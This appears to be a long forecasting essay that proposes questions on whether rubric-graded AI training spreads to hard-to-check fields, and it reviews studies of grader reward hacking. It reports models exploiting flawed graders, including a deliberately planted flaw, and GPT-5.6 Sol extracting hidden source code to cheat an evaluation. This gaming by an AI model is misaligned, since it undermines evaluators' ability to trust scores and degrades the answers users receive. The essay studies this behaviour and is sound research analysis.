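Some forecasters expect AI to overtake human researchers completely before most of these questions resolve. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone as roughly the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best ones and have no AI. Its forecasters, from the group behind *AI 2027*, all think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance for 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under".

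The prediction is bold, and it would be obvious if it came true, but it would be weak evidence about graders. In machine learning, a company can have an AI propose an experiment, run it on the company's own computers and use the measured result as the reward. That is training on a checkable outcome, even if the check is slow and expensive. Such training could make an AI a superb machine learning researcher while model graders remained useless for history, education or psychology.

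The forecasts below therefore include behavioral science, where companies can't get results so easily. An outside group can afford to run an online experiment, but it takes days or weeks and needs human volunteers. Companies may try to replace those volunteers with simulated people. thezvi mentions that Colgate has replaced its market research with simulated consumers and claims 90% accuracy. He presumes this will work well for any given question but warns against optimizing too hard against the simulation, which amounts to reward hacking.

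### Three forecasts

A proposed panel would use 200 research goals at each date, half in machine learning and half in behavioral science. For each goal, an experienced researcher and an AI would each write a two-page proposal with the same background reading, budget and deadline. The researchers couldn't use AI. Two specialists would independently read each pair, without knowing which proposal was the AI's, and choose the project they would rather spend their next three months on.

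The goals would have to be new each time. By 2028 someone may have answered a question from 2026, and an AI trained on the answer would seem to have better research judgment than it does. But new goals also mean new human proposals, which could be better or worse than the old ones. The organizers should keep a copy of an open model from 2026 and have it write proposals for the 2028 goals too. If its win rate has changed, either the human proposals or the reviewers' standards have changed, and the organizers can correct for that.

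The panel's results would be too noisy to use if its reviewers were as inconsistent as Si's. If two reviewers agreed on only 56% of pairs, each would be choosing the better proposal about 67% of the time, since 0.67² + 0.33² is about 0.56. Even an AI whose proposals were always better would then win only 67% of comparisons. A trial run should show at least 60% agreement before the questions open (proposed), which would raise the maximum win rate to about 72%. Choosing reviewers who work on the exact topic and paying them for an hour per pair should improve agreement.

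The organizers would then run both proposed experiments for each of the 100 behavioral science goals. The same team would run both experiments in a pair without knowing who proposed which, and would decide how to analyze the results before starting. New reviewers would read the two reports and say which study taught them more. A proposal wouldn't lose just because its hypothesis was false, since a clear negative result can be very informative. At an assumed $3,000 per experiment for volunteers and staff, each round of 200 would cost about $600,000, which is expensive for a forecasting project but not for an AI company that says it is automating science.

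The baseline models would be the best public ones on 31 December 2026. For proposals, a reasonable guess is a 50% win rate (proposed), because reviewers liked AI ideas even in 2024 but METR's staff still found nothing they could use. For completed experiments, 40% seems more likely (proposed). The baseline experiments would run in the first half of 2027. The 2028 round would use models available on 30 June, which leaves six months for the work. All the probabilities below are proposed, and the gains are again in log-odds.

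| Question | Date | P(yes), widening | P(yes), stall | Belief in widening after a yes | After a no | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' preference for AI proposals gains at least 0.25 | End of 2027 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 59% | 39% | 0.03 bits |
| Experts' preference for AI proposals gains at least 0.5 | End of 2028 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 67% | 32% | 0.09 bits |
| Experts' preference for the results of AI-proposed experiments gains at least 0.6 | End of 2028 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 73% | 36% | 0.10 bits |

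The thresholds for proposals are win rates of 56% for 2027 and 62% for 2028, from a baseline of 50%. They are lower than the thresholds for writing because disagreement among reviewers shrinks any gain. Chance would typically shift the measured gain by about 0.15, so the 2028 threshold is fairly unlikely to be reached by chance, while the 2027 threshold mainly gives an early indication.

If the widening view is right, companies should beat the 2028 threshold comfortably. Goel and colleagues reached 0.85 with a small model. Automating research is also one of the leading companies' main goals, so neglect would be a less plausible explanation for a miss here than in journalism. The probability is no higher than 0.70 because companies may already have used up the easy gains and because noisy reviews could hide real progress.

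The stall view's 0.35 allows for two ways that proposals could improve without a grader that can recognize a promising idea. Some features of a good proposal are easy to check, such as a control group and enough participants. Better pretraining also gives a model wider knowledge of what other researchers have tried, which helps it avoid repeating their work.

The question about results requires a rise from 40% to about 55%. Both probabilities are lower here because an idea has to work when tested on real volunteers, and because chance shifts the measured gain more, by a little under 0.25. The stall view's probability falls by a larger proportion, since proposals that only look better would no longer help. If an AI's behavioral experiments did teach experts more than those of experienced researchers, people who hold the stall view would have to accept that transfer from mathematics and code,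 or better pretraining, had produced something close to scientific taste.

The questions about proposals and results overlap, and their answers matter more together than separately. If the win rate for proposals rose to 65% while the win rate for results stayed at 40%, the widening view would technically be right, because experts would have confirmed the gain in proposals. But AI companies would have trained their models to write excellent proposals for research that turns out to be mediocre.

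If experts' preference for AI proposals rose sharply in machine learning but stayed flat in behavioral science, that would be equally informative. It would suggest that AI still improves fastest where a computer can check the outcome. General improvement from pretraining should help in both fields, and so should model graders if they work as well as the widening view requires, but companies can reward ideas with the results of millions of automatic experiments only in machine learning.

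## Forecasts that test whether model graders are the cause

The forecasts for writing, medicine and research measure whether experts come to prefer AI's work more often, but a rise wouldn't show that model graders caused it. A fairly cheap experiment could test that directly.

### The matched-control test

The experiment would train two copies of one model on the same questions from one field, such as medical advice, for the same number of steps. One copy would get a rubric reward. The other, the *matched control*, would get the same material but no scores from a model grader. Experts who had never seen the rubric would compare the two copies' answers without knowing which copy wrote which. Both copies would have the same pretraining and earlier training in mathematics and code, so these could not explain a difference between them.

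The control should be a model that has studied the field's material without a grader. Some comparisons use an untrained model instead, which hasn't studied that material at all, and this can matter a great deal. The experts who preferred rubric-trained research plans, for example, were comparing them with the untrained model's plans. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with rubric rewards in medicine, science, writing and general conversation. Their average score on seven benchmarks rose from 39.2 to 45.6. Other copies only imitated example answers, with no grader scoring their attempts, and their average reached 45.0. Rubric training therefore raised the average by 6.4 points over no training, but only 0.6 over imitation.

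The control should therefore learn from good example answers to the same questions. The organizers would also have to check that nobody had used a model grader to pick the examples.

Several experiments from 2026 have part of this design. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports on a system that looks up documents and answers questions from them, trained with a rubric reward and, as a good control, without one. Model judges that didn't use the rubric scored the rubric-trained versions higher in every run, but only slightly. One judge's average rose from 0.637 to 0.648 on a scale from 0 to 1.

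*CLR-voyance* (2026) used suitable judges, clinicians who compared a rubric-trained medical model with its starting model before they reviewed any rubrics. But the starting model had no further training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the rubrics from the effect of training in general. For *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), human evaluators compared 30 pairs of research reports by two models of the same size, but both models had learned from rubrics, so the result can't show whether rubrics helped. *ActReview* (2026), on writing peer reviews, compares custom rubrics with a fixed rubric and with a general-purpose grader. That is a good way to find out which kind of grading works best, but every version uses a model grader, so the comparison can't show whether using one makes a difference.

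### Cheap graders and better ones

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, tested how much the grader's quality matters. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions. In each field, a cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, graded one copy's answers, and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded another's.

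Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had just started to mark as met. They calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) all judged to be unmet.

| Training grader | Field | Undeserved share of new credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39% early in training, 65% late |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63% early, 75% late |
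| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15% to 21% throughout |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19% to 28% throughout |

Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes. For example, when a criterion required two things, they often gave credit for an answer that had only one.

The stronger grader also kept training useful for longer. With the weaker grader, the medical copy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the stronger grader, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. This fits the widening view, which predicts larger and longer-lasting gains from a better grader.

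But the answers may not have become better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare answers from the untrained model and from the medical copy trained with the stronger grader. The judges chose the trained copy's answers for 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answers for 78.4% when they didn't. The trained copy's answers were nearly three times as long and more complete, but less accurate and less relevant. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted material. Training against such a rubric could therefore make answers worse even if the grader applied it perfectly.

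The size of this reversal is open to doubt. The judges were told to score a long answer with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. That is sensible, but it may have biased them toward the untrained model's short answers. On HealthBench's conversations, the same three judges preferred the untrained model in only 57% of non-tied cases.

A less prominent result from the same study fits Ruthenis's prediction of a fixed-size gain. The untrained model earned 75% of the available medical reward when the researchers put the criteria in its instructions. Without them it earned 25%, and training with the cheap grader never raised that above 38%. The model could already meet most of the criteria, so training may mainly have taught it to do so without being told. That gain would run out once the model did everything it was already capable of.

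### What happens when training goes on

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) followed the same problem over longer runs, training Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and again using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much to run, also graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions.

In medicine, the largest model's scores from both graders rose until about step 240. The score from Claude then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. In science, the score from Claude fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. A grader that was merely stricter would have given lower scores throughout, so strictness can't explain why one score fell while the other rose.

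To fix this, the researchers leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. Suppose a model has learned to open every answer with a bulleted summary because that satisfies the criterion "well organized", whatever the summary says. With the full rubric, the model gets credit for this every time. With half the criteria missing, it gets credit only about half the time, so it has more incentive to answer the question well. All attempts at a question are scored with the same shortened rubric so that their scores are comparable.

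| Claude's score for the largest model | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About half the criteria left out | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The remedy slowed the decline but hardly raised the peak. Even with the remedy, the science score ended 16 points below its peak. The widening view implies that additional training will keep producing gains, so this result is not enough to support it. However, Yang and colleagues trained only with the cheap grader, and nearly all their results come from a single run of each version.

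### Planting a flaw in the grader

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly what is wrong with a grader, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a flaw to theirs in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their grader scored answers normally, then added a 0.5 bonus if an answer had a particular irrelevant feature. The feature was certain words, good wishes, praise for the answer itself, or a set format. They used the score without the bonus as the measure of real quality.

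They tested each flaw by training Qwen3-4B on health questions and on general instructions. The model exploited the flaw in six of the eight cases, and in one of them it filled its answers with the word "empower".

The hacking began between step 68 and step 478, and it started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. On general instructions, the favored words were slightly more common in successful answers early in training, and the hacking began at step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, and that hacking didn't begin until step 478, so an experiment that stopped at step 300 would have missed it.

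Wang and colleagues also trained a copy using a grader with no planted flaw. Its HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4, while the score of the copy whose grader rewarded self-praise fell to 36.1. The flaw was the only planned difference between the two copies, so this is good evidence that a bad grader can ruin training. It's much weaker evidence that a good grader produces gains doctors would notice, because a model also did the final scoring.

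### Why the judges have to be people

The medical results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* look bad for rubric training. The 4B model's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria that doctors had agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria.

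The researchers blame the way rubrics add up points, which lets an answer make up for missing a vital criterion by meeting easy ones, as in the swollen-calf example. They tried giving credit only when an answer met a whole group of related criteria and avoided a listed failure. This raised the second score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's. The copy that imitated examples scored higher than the untrained model on the same measure, so rubric training would have scored lower than a matched control.

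The researchers then had two judge models compare answers from the trained and untrained models without a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the *untrained* model.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| General conversation | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

On writing tasks, the rubric-trained model won almost every comparison. This is some evidence that AI training can spread beyond easily checked tasks, although model judges may favor smooth prose, as general readers do. On science tasks, one judge almost always chose the trained model and the other almost always chose the untrained one. At least one of them must be a poor guide to scientists' opinions, and adding more model judges wouldn't show which.

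Mahmoud and colleagues checked their three judges against medical and science experts, on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. The judges matched the experts about as well as experts usually match each other, which is also true of HealthBench's own grader. But each of those verdicts was about a single criterion. Nobody asked the experts which whole answer they preferred, the question on which the judges' verdicts changed when they worked without the rubric.

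### How transfer would show itself

A third trained copy would make the test much more informative. It would get the same amount of reinforcement learning as the rubric-trained copy, but only on mathematics and code. Suppose the field is writing and editors compare each copy's articles with those of the untrained model. In this invented example, the copies' expert win rates would point to different causes:

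| Cause of the improvement | Rubric rewards for writing | Imitation of good articles | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model grader | 65% | 54% | 52% |
| The example articles | 64% | 65% | 52% |
| Transfer | 54% | 54% | 64% |

If both the rubric-trained copy and the mathematics copy reached 65%, that would mean graders and transfer both work. If only the mathematics copy improved, that would support Amodei's argument about transfer but not the widening view.

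Training in mathematics could also help indirectly, by producing better graders. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both problem-solvers and graders on questions with known answers, and found that models that solved more problems were generally better graders. If training in mathematics improved a grader, and that grader was then used to train another model to write, the result would support the widening view, because the grader would still have been necessary.

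Rubric training could also transfer to other fields, but there is little evidence of that so far. After Wang and colleagues trained a model on health questions with the unflawed grader, its score on a writing benchmark fell from 4.5 to 4.1. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the copy of Qwen3-4B trained on science rubrics improved from 41.1 to 44.7 on multiple-choice science questions, but the copy trained on medical rubrics fell from 65.2 to 62.6 on medical exam questions. Both of these tests have answer keys, so bias in a model judge's scoring can't explain either change.

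### Two forecasts

In one field, either writing, medical advice or research planning, experts would compare answers from the rubric-trained copy with answers from the copy that imitated examples. They would judge 400 pairs at each of two points in training. In the small-model experiments, quality peaked around steps 200 to 350 and hacking began as late as step 478, so the first comparison should be at about step 250 and the second at about step 1,000. A company that trains in larger steps could instead compare the copies before and after a fourfold increase in the number of graded attempts. The control would also train for longer, and the developers could improve the grader during training.

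The 800 comparisons would cost about $69,000 at GDPval's average of $86 per review. The computing would cost less. One run by Mahmoud and colleagues used 16 processors for about a day and a half, which would cost roughly $1,700 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour.

Both forecasts depend on somebody publishing such a study. If nobody does, the questions should be void, because the lack of a study isn't evidence about graders. If there are several studies, the questions should be resolved using the one with the most expert comparisons rather than the one with the most favorable result, which could be luck. All the probabilities are proposals and assume that a suitable study appears.

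| Question | Date | P(yes), widening | P(yes), stall | Belief in widening after a yes | After a no | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts prefer the rubric-trained copy to its matched control in at least 60% of comparisons | End of 2027 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 61% | 35% | 0.05 bits |
| The first comparison reaches 60%, and the gain grows by at least 0.3 in log-odds with four times as much training | End of 2028 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 79% | 35% | 0.13 bits |

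**A gain over the control.** If two copies were equally good, one would very rarely win 60% of 400 comparisons by chance. The probability of this result is still 0.45 under the stall view, because a fixed-size gain is compatible with that view. It is only 0.70 under the widening view, because imitation is hard to beat and most published studies will probably use small models and cheap graders. A negative result from such a study would leave open whether a leading company's grader could do better.

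**More gain from more training.** For a yes, a win rate that started at 60% would have to reach about 67%, so keeping the first gain wouldn't be enough. Chance would typically shift the measured difference by about 0.15, half the threshold. Under the stall view, the probability of a yes is 0.15, which allows for a plateau after step 1,000.

Zhou and colleagues found that graders missed more of the mistakes made by stronger models. If the same is true of essays and medical advice, a grader that is good enough at step 250 may no longer be good enough by step 1,000, because the model in training has improved. On the widening view, developers can keep up by upgrading the grader.

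If the answer is no, the rubric score will help explain why. A rising rubric score with a falling expert win rate would suggest reward hacking. If both fall, the training has probably gone wrong. In *Autorubric* (2026), for instance, a small model's average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data, then declined in the next two. The organizers should fix such a problem and repeat the run before anyone blames the grader.

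The gain could also grow only because experts kept writing new rubrics. The widening view would still pass the test, but training would spread only as fast as companies could hire those experts. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) cites research that found an accuracy gap of roughly 27 points between human-written and model-written rubrics. Adding more model-written rubrics brought diminishing returns, while adding human-written ones kept helping.

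## Writing the resolution criteria and putting the questions to forecasters

Each forecast so far fits in one row of a table, which is too short to include the detail needed to resolve disputes. For example, "Editors' preference for AI-written nonfiction gains at least 0.8 by the end of 2028" doesn't specify which editors count, whether a model that only a few companies can use is eligible, or what happens if the panel runs out of money. *Resolution criteria* are the written rules for deciding how a question is answered, and someone has to write them before anyone knows the result.

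### A complete question

The table turns the nonfiction forecast into a full question. All the rules and numbers in it are proposed.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Title | Will professional editors' preference for AI-written nonfiction rise by at least 0.8 in log-odds between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028? |
| Answer | Yes if the AI's odds of winning at the end of 2028 are at least 2.23 times its odds at the end of 2026. From a baseline of 40%, it would need just under 60%. |
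| Task source | Editors at ten publications write 400 briefs, each with source documents, a style guide and a length of 1,500 words. Every round uses the same briefs, which stay secret until the question resolves. |
| Human articles | Writers with at least five years of paid nonfiction work get $750 per article. They can't use AI, and they hand in their drafts. |
| Eligible models | Any general-purpose model that the American public can use or buy on 31 December 2026 (for the baseline) or 31 December 2028. Limited previews don't count, nor do models fine-tuned on one author or publication. |
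| Choice of model | The four companies with the highest scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index each enter one model. Editors outside the main panel rank the four models' articles on 50 spare briefs, and the winner goes into the main test. |
| Attempts | One article per brief, for at most $50 of computing. The model can revise its own drafts, but nobody can edit its work or pick the best of several versions. |
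| Experts | At least 40 editors who have chosen or edited nonfiction for publication for five years. None has taken money from an AI company in the past two years, and none judges more than ten pairs per round. |
| Blinding | The organizers put both articles in the same plain format and in random order. Each editor picks the one they would rather publish, then guesses which is the AI's. |
| Ties | Half a win for each side |
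| Payment | $100 per comparison, whatever the verdict |
| Cheating | An article loses if it copies text from elsewhere or contains a message to the judges. |
| Deadline | The organizers publish the results by 31 March 2029, or by 30 June at the latest. |
| Fallback source | GDPval's expert-judged win rates for editors and journalists, if OpenAI has published them for models from both dates using the same method |
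| Annulment | Neither source has usable results by 30 June 2029, or none of the four companies releases a new flagship model for 12 months in a row. A round with fewer than 300 valid comparisons isn't usable. |
| Disputes | Three people with no stake in the answer, who make no forecasts themselves, decide within 30 days. They can interpret the rules but can't change the threshold. |

The organizers would run an extra round at the end of 2027 to resolve the earlier nonfiction question. They would also have to buy access to the models on terms that stop the companies from training on the briefs.

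The separate ranking on spare briefs is meant to keep luck out of the result. If all four models took the main test and the organizers reported the best score, that score would probably reflect luck as well as ability, and it would tend to rise with the number of models they tried in 2028.

The editors' guesses about which article is the AI's would help explain a surprising result. If editors came to prefer the AI's articles less often while getting much better at spotting them, the reason might be dislike of AI rather than worse articles.

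At these rates, the human articles would cost $300,000 and three rounds of 400 comparisons would cost $120,000. The rankings on spare briefs, at $200 each, would add about $30,000, and having editors judge 100 of the old AI articles again in 2027 and 2028 would add $20,000. That comes to about $470,000, and computing could raise the total to as much as $560,000. This is much more than the earlier estimate for 200 pairs, but Epoch AI thinks GDPval likely cost millions of dollars.

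The rule about a year without a new flagship model separates a technical forecast from a political one. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that AI forecasters have a much better record on technical progress than on politics or culture, and that politics and culture will increasingly shape what happens to AI. A forecaster who knows a lot about model graders may have no special insight into whether governments will halt training.

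### How many comparisons are enough

If a model's true win rate is p and editors make n independent comparisons, the usual margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 400 comparisons and a true rate of 50%, the measured rate should fall within 4.9 percentage points of the true rate about 95% of the time (1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 400)). The margin for the change between two rounds of this size is √2 times as large, or 6.9 points, because each round has its own error.

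| Comparisons per round | Margin for one round | Margin for the change between two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±13.9 points |
| 200 | ±6.9 | ±9.8 |
| 400 | ±4.9 | ±6.9 |
| 800 | ±3.5 | ±4.9 |
| 1,600 | ±2.5 | ±3.5 |

(The "typical" chance errors in earlier sections are about half these margins.)

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many comparisons, so going far beyond 400 is expensive. A larger sample makes close calls less common, but if the true gain is exactly at the threshold, the question is as likely to resolve yes as no at any sample size. With a threshold 20 points above the baseline and 400 comparisons per round, a true gain of 13 points would have only about a 2.5% chance of resolving yes, and a true gain of 27 points would have about the same chance of resolving no. With 100 comparisons per round, this uncertain range would widen to between 6 and 34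 points.

These figures assume independent comparisons. The organizers could save money by commissioning only 100 articles and having four editors judge each pair, but the four would often agree because they were reading the same two texts. If m editors judge each pair and their verdicts have a correlation of r, then

effective comparisons = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If four editors judge each pair and their verdicts on it correlate at 0.4, 400 verdicts give only as much information as about 182 independent ones, and the margin of error for one round grows to about 7 percentage points. The specimen question therefore uses 400 briefs, with one editor per pair.

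Using the same briefs and human articles in each round reduces the margin of error on the change, because some human articles will be very hard to beat in both years. If verdicts on the same brief in 2026 and 2028 have a correlation of 0.3, the margin shrinks from 6.9 points to about 5.8.

### How questions go wrong

**The source disappears or changes.** SWE-bench Verified lost its value as a coding measure while forecasters were still using it. Sometimes a company stops measuring what a question depends on. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which 421 people made predictions for 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion from medium to high. The median forecast was 40%, but OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework in April, so the forecasts could not be scored.

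METR's staff saw a risk that their own measure would not give a clear answer. Around the end of 2025 Nikola, who appears to work there, asked about a dozen colleagues how long the 50% time horizon would be by the end of 2026. On average they gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. But they put the chance of an unambiguous answer at only about 60%, because METR might not have enough long tasks to report a number.

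A fallback rule can keep a question resolvable but change what it measures. *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* is a market on Manifold, a site where anyone can open a prediction market in play money. It concerns a test based on problems that held up OpenAI's own researchers. If OpenAI changes the test, the market resolves on the latest official version, which could be easier or harder than the one people were forecasting. METR's change of task suite in January, for example, lengthened GPT-5's time horizon by more than half.

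**Cheating changes the score.** METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on how METR treats such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
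|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Throw them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three robust. The highest is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, which is about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. So two forecasters who agree completely about what GPT-5.6 Sol can do could still give answers to a question about it that differ by about 20 months of progress.

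The remedy is to decide in advance how to treat hacks. Manifold's *What will be the best GSOBench score by Dec 31, 2026?* resolves on a "hack-adjusted" score. GSOBench tests how well models make software run faster. A task counts only if the model reaches at least 95% of the human speedup on its first attempt and passes every correctness test.

**The best model may not have been tested or fully released.** Another question in the 2025 survey was about the top score on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems. It resolved at 1.13, based on Gemini 3 Pro's results on five of the seven. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might well have done better, but nobody had run them. The median forecast of 1.1 looks nearly perfect partly because those models weren't tested.

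Model previews can also change the baseline while a survey is open. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes, so people who answered in the last three days could have known that the baseline had doubled. If the question had covered only released models, someone would also have had to decide whether a preview counts.

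**The wording proves ambiguous.** In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra published ten predictions on Planned Obsolescence about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She gave five tasks about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. One of the harder tasks was to write from scratch "a paper that could get published" in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue.

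By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, and proof-checking programs had confirmed the results. In her review for Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra says she was ready to count the prediction as beaten until several people objected that AI couldn't explain its research well enough to write the paper by itself. She now calls the outcome ambiguous, but considers the prediction "beaten in spirit" because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. She adds that AI still writes so poorly that it might not complete the task even by the end of the year.

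This ambiguity concerns the very point on which the widening and stall views disagree. A program can check the proof but not whether mathematicians would enjoy reading the paper. Anyone who cites this prediction as evidence of AI's progress on hard-to-check work would need to know which half came true. Two questions would have avoided the problem, one on whether a proof-checker accepts the result and another on whether a journal accepts the paper without human editing.

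Here is how her ten predictions stood on 13 August:

| Area | Easier task (about 80%) | Harder task (about 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Done: play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Not done: match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 |
| Logistics | Unclear: organize a child's birthday party | Not done: organize a wedding for 100 guests |
| Video | Not yet, but on track: a coherent four-minute film | Not done: a festival-quality film of over ten minutes |
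| Making games | Probably done: a passable two-hour visual novel | Not done: ten hours of play as good as a named classic |
| Mathematics | Done: solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Ambiguous: the publishable paper |

Cotra graded these with a lot of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. On the birthday party, Fable's answer was that it had probably happened somewhere without being documented, and Sol's was that it probably hadn't. The question was whether AI *could* do it, so the lack of a documented party doesn't settle the answer. The specimen question avoids "could" and resolves on the result of a test that someone has to run.

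Overall, she estimates that AI is reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she expected. But she warns that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Any list of forecast questions could have the same bias, because if writers keep only the questions with clear criteria, they will tend to leave out the work on which the two views differ.

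**The creator of a question may change its rules after it opens.** A Manifold market on the predictions in *AI 2027* included the claim that AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches. After the market opened, its creator explained that this would require an established consensus that AI can fully replace a junior software engineer. That is a different claim, since a junior engineer does plenty that no degree covers. The creator also specified that a question about annual revenue meant revenue for the whole calendar year, not the rate at the year's end, and these figures are very far apart for a company whose revenue is growing several-fold a year.

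Good resolution criteria specify even the dull details. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) covers Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 academic questions. Its criteria state which column of the web page supplies the answer, what time of day the organizers will check it, and the score to beat when the question opened, 38.3%. Before opening a question about writing or medicine, the organizers of that question could invent 20 borderline outcomes and have several people and AI models resolve each one. Any disagreements would show where the wording needs more work.

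### How AI 2027's predictions did

*AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 could be checked before most others in this field. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) grades each quantitative prediction by pace, where 1 means events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall grade was about 0.65.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, from a starting point of 72% | 74.5%, or about a fifth of the predicted gain |
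| $18 billion in annualized revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |
| Growth of METR's 80% coding horizon | 1.04 times the predicted pace, or 0.66 times, depending on the prediction |

The last row has two grades because the original graph contained a mistake. Coding progress was a third too slow compared with the curve the group published, but on schedule compared with the curve its model should have produced.

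The overall grade also depends on how the group averaged. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, while averaging all the predictions gives 75%, with a median of 84%. The group prefers the first method because it thinks computing is less important than its share of the list suggests. That's a reasonable argument, but the group made it after seeing the results. Simpler scorecards also depend on scoring choices. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

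The AI Futures Project's estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research show why a baseline should be rechecked before later results are compared with it. After publishing the scenario, the group learned of a METR trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, and it lowered its estimate for early 2025. Its estimate for late 2025 was then about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, so a comparison with the original number hid almost all of the year's progress. In reply to a reader, the group conceded that this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh. To avoid the same problem, the specimen question has editors judge some of the 2026 articles again in 2028.

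The group judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on track, but these were easier to meet. One was that AI agents would be "impressive in theory" but unreliable in practice, which almost anyone would have confirmed. Another was that there would be no further unprompted incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The group couldn't decide how much the MechaHitler episode counted, because users had provoked part of it.

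In August 2026 the group graded itself again. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace it had predicted. Progress may have sped up, but the group had also removed some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where it had done badly. It also regretted measuring public concern about AI with a survey that showed no change while AI seemed much more prominent. It now makes its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible.

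None of these grades is very relevant to model graders. The scenario's claim that models will be able to verify subjective work is dated early 2027 and includes no number. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) is a useful precedent for grading that claim, because it grades another well-known AI forecast and states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

### Where to put the questions

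A forecasting platform for these questions has to reward honest probabilities, keep forecasters interested for two years and let a panel of editors or doctors decide the answers.

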